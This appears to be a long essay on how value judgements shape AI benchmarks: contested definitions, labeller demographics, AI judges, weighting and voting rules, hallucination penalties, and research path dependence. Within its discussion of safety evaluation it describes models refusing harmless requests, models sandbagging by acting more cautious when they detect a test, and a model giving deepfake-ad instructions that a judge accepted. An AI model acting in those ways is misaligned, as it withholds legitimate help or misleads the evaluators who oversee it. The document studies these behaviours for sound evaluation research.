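Perspective at least had a definition. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how common that is by reviewing 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The search began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, an AI model cut them to 522, and human reviewers selected the final 445. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each paper's definition, tasks, scoring and claims.

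They found a definition in 78.2 per cent of the papers, but judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", to be contested. Nearly 60 per cent of the benchmarks therefore measured something that was either undefined or disputed. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

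These percentages are only approximate, because most papers had one main reviewer, and when two people coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524, about halfway between chance and full agreement. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. People disagree about what harmlessness means, so a paper can reasonably use a contested definition, and stating it lets readers object. Papers that give no definition are more worrying, because readers can't tell which meaning they used.

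Checking validity involves values too. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that preferring one kind of validity to another is partly an ethical choice. A common check, as with IQ tests, is whether a score predicts something people care about. A toxicity score might be checked against whether users leave a discussion or whether the targets of abuse feel unsafe, and it could predict one well and the other badly.

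### What counts as the right answer

Most benchmarks apply their definitions through reference answers, which researchers often call "ground truth". *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that when everyone uses a benchmark, its makers' choices start to look like natural facts. For *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) read the papers behind 30 popular benchmarks to trace who made those choices. People had written or labelled data for 29 of them. In 17 cases the paper gave no demographic information about these people, and no paper gave their age, gender or ethnicity. Where a paper named the labellers' country, it was always in North America.

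Kraft and colleagues then used Wikidata, a public database, to look up the people and places mentioned in 20 of the datasets. Datasets based on Wikipedia mentioned far more men than women, and most places were in North America and Western Europe. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, 179 questions contained "he", "man" or "his", and 49 contained a female equivalent. The papers contained too little information about the labellers to test whether the labellers' backgrounds caused the skew.

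A skewed set of questions can still have correct answers. One CommonsenseQA item asks what a man is practising when he works hard on his sculpture, and the answer would be the same for a woman. Adding women to the questions would fix the imbalance. The remedy is less obvious for BoolQ, whose yes/no questions come from Google searches and where the United States accounts for 56 per cent of the locations. BoolQ may be a fair sample of what people ask Google in English. Calling it biased assumes that it should represent some other population, such as everyone who might use a chatbot.

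In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) studied MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Developers have often quoted MMLU scores as a measure of general knowledge and translated the test into other languages. The researchers asked 200 people to mark which of 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject, required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. At least three people checked each question, and a mark counted if at least half of them agreed.

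By this test, 28 per cent of the questions depended on such knowledge. Of the culture labels, 86.5 per cent were Western, and 84.9 per cent of the questions about a region concerned North America or Europe. In the humanities, 68 per cent of questions were culturally sensitive, compared with about 3 per cent in science and engineering. When Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models, the ranking on the culturally sensitive questions differed from the overall ranking by an average of 5.7 rank changes, compared with 3.4 for the other questions. Part of this difference arises because the other questions made up 72 per cent of the sample and so were bound to resemble the whole more closely.

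Knowing about a culture is different from accepting its values. A question about American accounting rules has the same answer in Lagos as in Chicago, so the only issue is whether it belongs on a test of general knowledge. But MMLU also has a subject called Moral Scenarios, whose instructions specify "moral standards in the US", and its reference answers are correct only by those standards. Stating the standard turns a moral question into a factual one about American morals. But the average score across the 57 subjects doesn't show that qualification, and a Yoruba translation would still test models on American morals.

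Other benchmark makers have also stated where their standards apply. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) covers social biases along nine dimensions that matter in the United States. Stating this scope helps only if people who use the test elsewhere take it into account.

### When labellers disagree

Singh's team settled disagreements by majority vote. Other benchmark makers average the ratings or ask an expert to decide. Each method produces a single answer per item, and anyone who sees only that answer can't tell whether the vote was 10 to 0 or 6 to 4.

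Split votes have several causes, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate mathematically. Raters may interpret an item differently. They may slip through inattention. Or they may find two answers reasonable and have to pick one. Let θ\* be the distribution of raters' considered views, with "both answers are reasonable" as one possible view. Let E be a matrix that gives the chance of each slip, and F a matrix that gives the chance of each pick when raters must choose. Then the observed votes are

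O = F(Eθ\*).

Suppose 100 careful raters read a sarcastic comment. Thirty consider it toxic, 40 consider it harmless and 30 think either answer is reasonable. If 24 of the undecided raters choose "toxic", the comment gets 54 "toxic" votes and the benchmark labels it toxic. If only 6 do, it gets 36 and is labelled harmless. The raters' views are the same in both cases. An instruction such as "if in doubt, mark it as toxic" could change the label, and whoever writes that instruction has decided which mistake is worse. This is another case of inductive risk, and few readers of a leaderboard would look for it in the rating instructions.

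Guerdan and colleagues also had five commercial AI models judge the toxicity of online comments. The usual method picks the model that agrees most with the single labels. That model performed 34 per cent worse than the one the researchers picked after allowing for raters who find more than one answer reasonable.

### When an AI model is the judge

AI models now do much of this judging. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed used an AI judge for at least part of the scoring, while 13 per cent used human ratings. The practice spread after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with people more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other.

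Recent evidence also suggests that language models' toxicity ratings are close to people's on average. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten models to rate the toxicity of 521 sentences, using various prompts and scales, and compared the results with ratings from 15 people per sentence. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models' average ratings typically differed from the human ones by 0.16 points, while Perspective's were 0.82 points below the human ones.

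The details of the set-up still mattered. When the scale ran from −3 to 3, the judges overrated toxicity by an average of 0.31 points, perhaps because zero suggests "neutral". In another task, judges marked answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong and were 96.5 per cent accurate, but the share of their mistakes that came from accepting a wrong answer differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models. Choosing between two equally accurate judges can therefore mean choosing whether to risk accepting more wrong answers or rejecting more right ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis which found that researchers had validated the AI judge against people in fewer than 8 per cent of the studies that used one.

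Even a validated judge may agree with some people more than others. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which covers judges of software documentation, finds that when raters disagree, combining their labels often makes an AI judge seem as good as a human.

In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked five American and five Chinese raters to evaluate 626 images of food, clothing and buildings, and kept the two groups separate. Ratings were fairly consistent within each group, but the correlation between the groups was slightly negative, at −0.12. Both groups agreed on which culture each image came from, so they had not misread the images. The researchers had chosen many items to split the groups, so the result doesn't show how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general.

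Six AI judges then rated the images. For Chinese scenes, their ratings on a five-point scale were on average 0.94 points from the Chinese raters' and 1.83 from the Americans'. The three judges from American companies leaned towards the Chinese ratings only slightly less than the three from Chinese companies did. Much of the lean arose because the judges rarely gave a 1 or a 2, which put them closer to whichever group was more generous, and for these images that was usually the Chinese group. This favoured one culture's standards, although nobody need have intended it. Telling the judges to answer as Americans reduced the lean but didn't remove it.

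In some tests the choice of judge hardly matters. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, reached the same main conclusions when it used a judge from another company and hid the countries' names. Judges can also be wrong. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a request in Telugu for ways to run a deepfake advertisement featuring a brand's spokesperson without permission. One model gave step-by-step instructions, and the AI judge accepted the reply because it included a discussion of ethics.

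### Whether anyone can benchmark ethics

Calling that verdict wrong assumes there is a right one. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody is entitled to assume this about ethics as a whole. A benchmark needs a ground truth to compare outputs with. In ethics, they say, that requires moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, and some way of knowing them. Philosophers dispute both. Some think moral claims express attitudes and so can't be true or false, and others think they are all false. A researcher who scores how ethical a model is therefore takes a side in an unresolved dispute, usually without noticing.

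They add that the usual substitutes for moral facts don't work. One is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. Philosophers design such dilemmas to bring out conflicts between principles, so there is no correct answer to score against. Another is the Moral Machine, an online game that collected opinions about whom a self-driving car should spare. Its data record what people say they would choose, which doesn't establish what a car ought to do. Finally, even if moral facts exist, no dataset covers all the rare situations that arise in life.

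But most moral questions aren't dilemmas. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help a user poison a neighbour, and LaCroix and Luccioni grant that rival moral theories often recommend the same act. Testers can collect cases like these without deciding whether moral facts exist, just as teachers can mark spelling tests even though English spelling rests only on what English speakers accept. The argument from rare situations is too broad, because it would also rule out benchmarks for medical advice. It gives people a reason to distrust a pass, but a test can still identify a failure, such as a model helping the poisoner.

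LaCroix and Luccioni could answer that such a test measures agreement with common opinion, and that slavery was once widely accepted. That is a good reason to describe the score accurately. They recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because people then have to say whose values they mean. Their argument works against a leaderboard that ranks models by how ethical they are, but not against a test of minimum standards that nearly everyone shares.

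It is also unclear how much a passing score reveals about a model. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024) criticises ETHICS, probably the most cited moral benchmark, for relying on moral theory, since knowing theory may do little to make anyone act well. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses the worry that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) therefore compares people's and models' reasons as well as their verdicts.

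Testers could also check whether a model is consistent. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) separates this question from which moral framework the model should adopt. The main moral theories all require consistency, so testers needn't choose among them. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) cites a study in which models' judgements of particular cases conflicted with the values they endorsed in a questionnaire. Still, someone has to decide which cases are alike. If a model condemns a rich thief more harshly than a poor one, some people will call it inconsistent and others fair.

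### Measurement error or disagreement about what is good

A sceptic could accept all these findings but attribute them to measurement error, which better methods will reduce. Much of the evidence fits this view, because benchmark makers can fix some of the problems without anyone having to change their mind about what is good. They can balance the men and women in their questions, number the versions of a classifier and train AI judges to use the whole scoring scale.

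Better sampling runs out when groups of careful raters continue to disagree. Suppose that a share *p* of the raters comes from group A and the rest from group B, and that the groups' average ratings are μ_A and μ_B. As the number of raters grows, the combined average approaches

μ = *p*μ_A + (1 − *p*)μ_B.

More raters make this average more precise, but they don't determine *p*. If group A gives a reply 2 points and group B gives it 4, the average will be 3 with a balanced panel and 2.4 with a panel that is 80 per cent group A, however many people take part. Setting *p* means deciding whose judgement should count. Testers could base it on the world's population, the product's users or the people the reply is about.

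The sceptic can respond by narrowing the question to "How would American adults rate this reply?", which has a factual answer that even Weber's Chinese reader would have to accept. Lee and colleagues similarly recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately. This removes the error from the score, but a company deciding whether its chatbot may give that reply to everyone still has to choose between the groups or find a compromise.

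But a lasting gap between groups doesn't always come from different values. In one of Lee's examples, Americans associate food from convenience stores with low quality, while people in mainland China expect fresh, reliable meals. Both groups may want fresh food and be right about their own shops. Researchers could test this by telling all the raters when the food in the picture was made. If the ratings converged, both groups had been missing that information, and a better description would solve the problem.

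Researchers could sort disputes about toxicity the same way, by telling raters that the person using a slur belongs to the group it insults. Raters who then changed their answer from toxic to harmless would only have lacked context, which a better tool could supply. Those who still called it toxic would be disagreeing with the speaker about what people ought to say.

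## How metrics, weights and pass marks trade one value against another

When a test covers several qualities, one model may be better at refusing dangerous requests and another at avoiding bias. Even if raters agreed on every label, anyone who wants to say which model is better overall must decide how much of one quality is worth giving up for the other.

### Weights as exchange rates

The usual way to combine scores is a weighted average,

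S = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is the score on dimension *i* and the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. If a model loses a point on dimension *i*, it needs *w*ᵢ/*w*ⱼ extra points on dimension *j* to keep the same total. This ratio is an exchange rate. If safety has a weight of 0.6 and politeness 0.2, three points of politeness make up for one lost point of safety.

In *Seeking Human Security Consensus*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) report scores that show how much the rate at which one value trades against another can matter. They tested six models on GVS-Bench, whose categories they derived from 1,126 reported incidents. Its three layers are basic safety, such as not encouraging suicide; integrity, which includes bias and disinformation; and contextual values, such as political leanings, where cultures differ. Scores run from 0 to 10.

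| Model | Basic safety | Integrity | Contextual values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.86 | 9.48 | 9.41 | 9.25 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.31 | 9.05 | 9.24 | 9.20 |
| Qwen 3 | 8.27 | 7.61 | 7.66 | 7.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.78 | 7.77 | 6.46 | 7.34 |
| Grok 4.1 | 8.28 | 5.87 | 7.08 | 7.07 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 6.13 | 4.73 | 5.89 | 5.58 |

With equal weights, Claude Opus 4 comes first. Now give basic safety a weight of *w* and split the rest equally between the other two layers. GPT-5.1 leads by 0.45 on basic safety and trails by an average of 0.30 on the others, so its overall lead is

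0.45*w* − 0.30(1 − *w*) = 0.75*w* − 0.30.

This is positive once *w* exceeds 0.4. At that point the other layers have weights of 0.3 each, so anyone who values a point of basic safety at more than one and a third points of either of the others should rank GPT-5.1 first. Equal weights are also a value judgment, because they treat a point on any layer as worth a point on any other.

Even that rate depends on the scales the testers chose. If He and colleagues had marked integrity out of 5 instead of 10, Claude's lead on integrity would have shrunk from 0.43 to about 0.22, and GPT-5.1 would have won with equal weights, without any change in either model's behaviour.

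Changing the weights affects only part of the ranking. Claude and GPT-5.1 beat the other four models on every layer, and DeepSeek comes last on every layer, so no choice of weights can change the top two or the bottom place. In the middle, Grok overtakes Gemini if basic safety has a weight above about 0.56. Part of a ranking can therefore be defended as neutral, because people with different priorities should agree on the order of two models when one is at least as good as the other on everything. Weights decide the order only among models with different strengths, as in ImpactBench, where the rankings also shifted with the weights.

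Averaging also lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on any other. He and colleagues describe their basic layer as "non-negotiable", yet in their average, good marks for political balance can cancel out bad advice about suicide. A minimum score would fit that description better. If the minimum for basic safety were 9, only GPT-5.1 would pass. If it were 8.5, Claude would pass too.

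The gap of 0.05 between the top two may be noise. He and colleagues used 90 text prompts, collected three answers to each from every model, and had GPT-5.2 grade them, so the grader came from the same company as one of the two leaders. People checked 648 of the grades and changed only 17, which supports the grading but doesn't show how much the averages would change with different prompts. Suppose the difference between the two models varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1 point. Its standard error would be 1/√90, or about 0.11 points, which is about twice the gap. According to *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), researchers rarely measure such variation, although it determines whether a difference in scores is meaningful. Better data might move the break-even weight to 0.3 or 0.5, but there would still be one as long as GPT-5.1 did better on basic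 safety and Claude did better on the rest.

### What voting theory says about rankings

Scores in different units, such as seconds of waiting and percentage points of accuracy, are hard to average. Benchmark makers can avoid setting an exchange rate between them by using only each test's ranking of the models. HELM, for example, compares models by how often one ranks above another.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, point out that such a benchmark is a kind of election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. Social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences, therefore applies to it. Its best-known result is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With three or more candidates, no way of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

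- It gives a consistent overall ranking for every possible set of votes.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter always decides the result.

HELM's method breaks the condition about A and B. Zhang and Hardt show this with nine tasks and three models, which a fourth model, D, then joins:

| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after D joins |
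|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

In this example, a model earns a win each time it ranks above another model on a task. Models A and B start with 10 wins each, and C has 7. After model D is added, B has 19, A has 16 and C has 9. B is now ahead of A, although their relative order hasn't changed on any task. D beats A on three tasks but never beats B, so B gains nine wins and A gains six.

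The same thing happens with real models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) used HELM's results for MMLU, a test which covers 57 subjects, to rank models by accuracy, response time and answer length. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus came third of 15 models. When the researchers added Llama 2, which finished last, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

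Majority voting avoids this fault because it compares two models at a time, but it can go round in circles. These are the rankings of three models in formal logic:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of three metrics. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 subjects.

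But they were searching for such failures, so the counts don't show how often a leaderboard reader would encounter one. Arrow's theorem also assumes that a method must handle every possible set of rankings, whereas the rankings from real metrics tend to follow patterns. Sometimes the models can be lined up, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in the line. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking. This pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics that Gordienko and colleagues examined.

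A consistent ranking can still favour somebody's priorities. In the formal logic example, GPT-3.5 ranks above GPT-4, despite getting 40 per cent of its answers right to GPT-4's 65 per cent, because two of the three metrics reward efficiency. Replacing answer length with a second measure of correctness could reverse that result. Choosing which metrics to include is therefore a way of setting weights, even if every metric counts equally.

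Zhang and Hardt also compared 18 benchmarks, some based on average scores and some on rankings. The more differently a benchmark's tasks ranked the models, the more its overall ranking could change for irrelevant reasons. These included adding weak models and mixing random labels into a task, which squeezes the task's scores together without changing their order. The researchers looked for the largest change they could cause, so rankings are usually steadier than their figures suggest. But the finding is a problem for summing up many different values in one league table, because the overall ranking is most reliable when the tasks rank models similarly, and in that case a single task would have given much the same ranking.

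### What a wrong answer should cost

A scoring rule can trade values against each other even on a test of plain facts, because a model can be right, be wrong or admit that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual scoring rule helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The group developed the argument in a 2026 *Nature* paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

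Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is the better strategy however small *p* is. Students learn to guess for the same reason when an exam doesn't penalize wrong answers.

Now let a wrong answer cost *L* points. A guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is above zero only if

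*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side, *t*, is the confidence a model needs before answering is worthwhile. Solving for the penalty gives *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). To make answering worthwhile only above 50 per cent confidence, a test should deduct 1 point for an error. For 75 per cent it should deduct 3, and for 90 per cent, 9. Some human exams have long deducted points for errors, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

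Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini. In every hundred questions, it gets 4.6 more right but also 56 more wrong, so GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds 4.6/56, or about 0.08 points. To prefer o4-mini, a person would have to think that one right answer makes up for twelve wrong ones. However, a heavy penalty can reward a useless model. With a penalty of 1 point, both totals are negative, and a model that answered every question with "I don't know" would beat them both.

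When the researchers told the models that only right answers counted and that they should guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8 per cent and o4-mini 20.2 per cent. o4-mini had led in ordinary accuracy because it was more willing to guess. Choosing accuracy as the metric therefore emphasised one quality over another, and would also have misled people who read it as a measure of knowledge.

Facts about a model can show how often it is wrong, but not how bad an error is compared with an unanswered question. Kalai and colleagues accept this and call the usefulness of a response "context specific and subjective". Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. In their 2025 paper, they rejected penalties matched to real harms as impractical, because those harms depend on the question, the application and the users.

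They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question instead, which they call an open rubric, and testing each model with several penalties. A good model would guess when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. The researchers tried this on four models with a simple safeguard against false answers, in which the model answers twice and says "I don't know" if the answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy, the safeguard lowered every model's score, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised every score, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini. A developer who wanted a high score would then have a reason to adopt the safeguard. Without it, all four models were still too confident and scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9, even though the question stated the penalty.

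Testers who publish results for every value of *t* postpone the value judgement, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities and leave the decision to others. But a leaderboard that ranks models in one list needs either a single value of *t* or an average over several, and someone has to choose the weights for that average. Developers can't postpone the judgement, because users seldom say how sure they want a chatbot to be, and the chatbot must still either answer or hold back.

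Only some evaluations have adopted this kind of scoring. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, might still score it below a fair answer containing invented facts. Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a "net score" that adds 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one, which sets *t* at 50 per cent. The testing company Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate alongside accuracy on its AA-Omniscience benchmark. In April 2026, according to the blog Live in the Future, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy yet recorded on that benchmark, 57 per cent, but when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten.

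Researchers also use such penalties in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes TruthRL, which fixes the penalty at 1, and Reinforced Hesitation, which trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method aims to let one model follow different confidence targets, so that users can choose the target.

### Refusing the harmless or answering the dangerous

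Safety tests involve a similar choice between two errors. A chatbot can refuse a harmless request or answer a dangerous one, and it often can't tell which kind it has received. Let *C*_R be the cost of refusing someone harmless and *C*_A the cost of answering someone dangerous. If *q* is the chance that the request is dangerous, refusing is better when *q* exceeds *C*_R/(*C*_R + *C*_A). The costs in this table are invented:

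| Request | Cost of wrongly refusing | Cost of wrongly answering | Refuse if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to open a locked door | 1 (a night in a hotel) | 9 (a burglary) | 10% |
| Which painkillers are dangerous together | 10 (an accidental overdose) | 30 (a deliberate overdose) | 25% |
| How to make a virus spread more easily | 10 (a delayed experiment) | 99,990 (an epidemic) | 0.01% |

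The size of each harm is partly a factual question. Better evidence could show how often a chatbot's answer helps a burglar who would otherwise have failed, but it can't settle how much worse a burglary is than a night in a hotel. The last column applies Rudner's point about drugs and belt buckles.

A pass mark makes the same trade less visibly. Suppose a strict bot answers 2 per cent of dangerous requests and refuses 20 per cent of harmless ones, while a lenient bot answers 6 per cent and refuses 4 per cent. A test that contains only dangerous requests and requires a 95 per cent refusal rate will pass the strict bot and fail the lenient one. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, then in every 100,000 requests the strict bot gives four fewer dangerous answers and almost 16,000 more needless refusals. Preferring it means treating one dangerous answer as at least as bad as about 4,000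 needless refusals.

That may be right for questions about viruses but absurd for questions about locks. It also depends on how often users make dangerous requests. If one request in ten were dangerous, the same preference would imply that a dangerous answer is only 36 times as bad as a needless refusal. A pass mark that suits one service can therefore be far too strict or too lax for another. Testing for both errors and setting a pass mark for each, as China's rules do, at least makes the trade-off visible.

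Existing models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on 192 models. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering requests that only look harmful. The correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77, where −1 would mean a perfect trade-off.

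This is true of current models but may not be true of later ones. A model that was better at telling a locked-out tenant from a burglar could refuse fewer tenants and help fewer burglars, without trading one value against another. But at any given level of skill, somebody must still decide how suspicious the model should be.

The study also contains a pass mark that the researchers call a policy choice. Some models may sandbag, meaning that they behave differently when they detect a test. The researchers imitated this by instructing models to be especially cautious under evaluation, then looked for improbable patterns of answers. They chose a threshold that wrongly flags 10 per cent of genuine models. It caught 90 per cent of the runs in which a model became cautious only in its weakest category of harm, and 97 per cent of those in which a trigger phrase set off the caution. A threshold that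 flagged more models would catch more sandbagging, but auditors would have to re-examine more honest models.

### How many kinds of safety there are

The eight benchmarks have different names, and someone who averages them has to assume that each adds something. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this assumption with methods that psychologists developed for human exams. They first estimated each model's ability on each benchmark from the formula

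P(safe response) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, *a* is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. "Ability" here means only a tendency to give the response that the benchmark rewards. They then used factor analysis, which looks for hidden factors like the *g* of IQ research. This part covered the 134 models with complete results.

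A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variation between models, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent. The researchers named the three factors after the benchmarks that went with them:

- *Refusal strictness* covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a third test of harmful requests, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end.
- *Truthfulness* covers TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests.
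- *Contextual harm* covers AdvBench, also a test of harmful requests, and Health-ORSC, which concerns health questions.

So the eight benchmarks measured fewer than eight distinct qualities, but more than one. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure nearly the same quality, with a correlation of 0.89, so averaging both in with the others counts it twice. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. A single safety score would hide the difference between a truthful model that is too permissive and an untruthful one that refuses everything suspicious.

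It is less certain that there are three factors. Some of the statistical criteria favoured two, and the researchers treat only "at least two" as a firm result. The third factor might also reflect how models phrase their replies rather than anything to do with harm. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks in the set that score replies by searching for particular strings of text, so models with similar phrasing might do well or badly on both. Rescoring the two with an AI judge would help test this. The researchers say that their names for the factors summarise a pattern and aren't necessarily validated constructs.

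Other evaluation frameworks have more named dimensions but less evidence that these are separate. GVS-Bench has 12 categories within its three layers, but He and colleagues tested only six models. Six models can differ in at most five independent ways, so their scores cannot show that all 12 categories are distinct, which would require results from many more models.

### Whether statistics can settle which dimensions matter

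If factor analysis can find the real dimensions of safety, it can replace some of the value judgements behind a list of dimensions. For example, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that it hardly matters which one gets more weight. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores where benchmarks measure different things and giving reasons for the weights in any combined score. They also want makers of new benchmarks to check whether their benchmarks measure anything the old ones don't.

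However, the ease of predicting rankings on a combined score is a poor guide to whether that score rewards the right behaviour. The researchers tried to predict models' rankings on several combined scores from only 25 questions. For the average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that refusals raised all three scores, increased the correlation to 0.96, the best result for any combination. But the reversed score gives a model credit for refusing harmless requests. The new average measures strictness very well, but a developer who tried to maximise it would build a chatbot that refused almost everything.

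As with IQ tests, the factors also depend on the choice of tests. None of the eight benchmarks was designed to test privacy, so privacy could not emerge as a factor.

The amount of variation doesn't measure importance either, because models may differ greatly in something trivial. Before the analysis, the researchers removed questions on which every model got the same result, since those questions can't help distinguish one model from another. If all 192 models had refused to explain how to make a nerve agent, the researchers would have removed that question, even though it would still be worth asking the next model.

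## How benchmarks steer research

The choice of tasks, labels and weights matters because few researchers can ignore the scores. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues note in *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) that reviewers often complain when a paper leaves out a certain dataset or doesn't beat the best score on it. Researchers therefore tend to choose the benchmarks that reviewers expect. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than 500 citations, and all of them used GLUE, the set of English-language tests from 2018.

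A high benchmark score helps a method get published and cited, so other researchers build on it. Companies then write software and design chips that suit the method, which makes further experiments with it cheaper. A rival method gets none of this help and falls further behind, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. This is path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to pursue.

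Suppose method A scores 70 on a benchmark and method B scores 65, and a year's work by the whole field would add 2 points to A or 3 points to B. If everyone works on whichever method is ahead, after ten years A will score 90 and B will still score 65, although the same effort would have taken B to 95. Anyone looking at the leaderboard would conclude that the field chose well. If a year's work had instead added 3 points to A and 2 to B, working on the leading method would have saved the field from wasting effort on B. Steering research by benchmark scores can therefore help or harm, and the leaderboard looks much the same in both cases.

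### The benchmark lottery

A method may come to be seen as the best partly because it suits the benchmarks that researchers happen to have adopted. Dehghani and colleagues call this the "benchmark lottery". To measure it, they averaged the scores of 55 models on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, over different selections of its eight tasks. Across the 70 possible selections of four tasks, six different models came first at least once, and the order of the top three changed with almost every selection.

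Many of the 55 models were variants of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The experiment therefore shows that luck helps decide which of several similar models wins, but not that other tasks would have put a very different method ahead.

They rely on an argument about GLUE for that larger claim. By their count, seven of its eight tasks require a model to compare two or more pieces of text. This suits transformers, which can relate each word in one text to every word in the other. They suggest, though nobody tested it at the time, that researchers might have put more work into convolutional networks, a design best known from image recognition, if GLUE had used different but equally practical tasks.

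Researchers who start working on a benchmark late compete with teams that have spent years collecting tricks, settings and trained models. A completely new approach has to beat all of that tuning almost at once, so making a small improvement to the leading method is safer.

### ImageNet and the rise of deep learning

The best-known historical case is ImageNet. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) uses it to study how one kind of method displaces another. From 2010 to 2017, teams competed each year to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. In the first two years, nobody entered a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers), and the lowest error rate was 25.8 per cent. In 2012, the only deep learning entry, AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4 per cent, about 10 points lower than the runner-up's. By 2014, nearly all the entries used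 deep learning.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had already used deep learning to win four computer vision competitions between May 2011 and September 2012, but the field hardly changed course. Dotan and Milli point to ImageNet's size to explain why it had so much more influence. Its main predecessor, PASCAL VOC, had 20 classes and 19,737 images in 2010, while ImageNet had 1,000 classes and more than 1.4 million images. When ImageNet's makers first described it in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would attempt thousands of objects before programs could recognise even one well. After 2012, many researchers took the need for large datasets for granted. The computing power used for leading models, which had doubled about every two years, began to double every three to four months.

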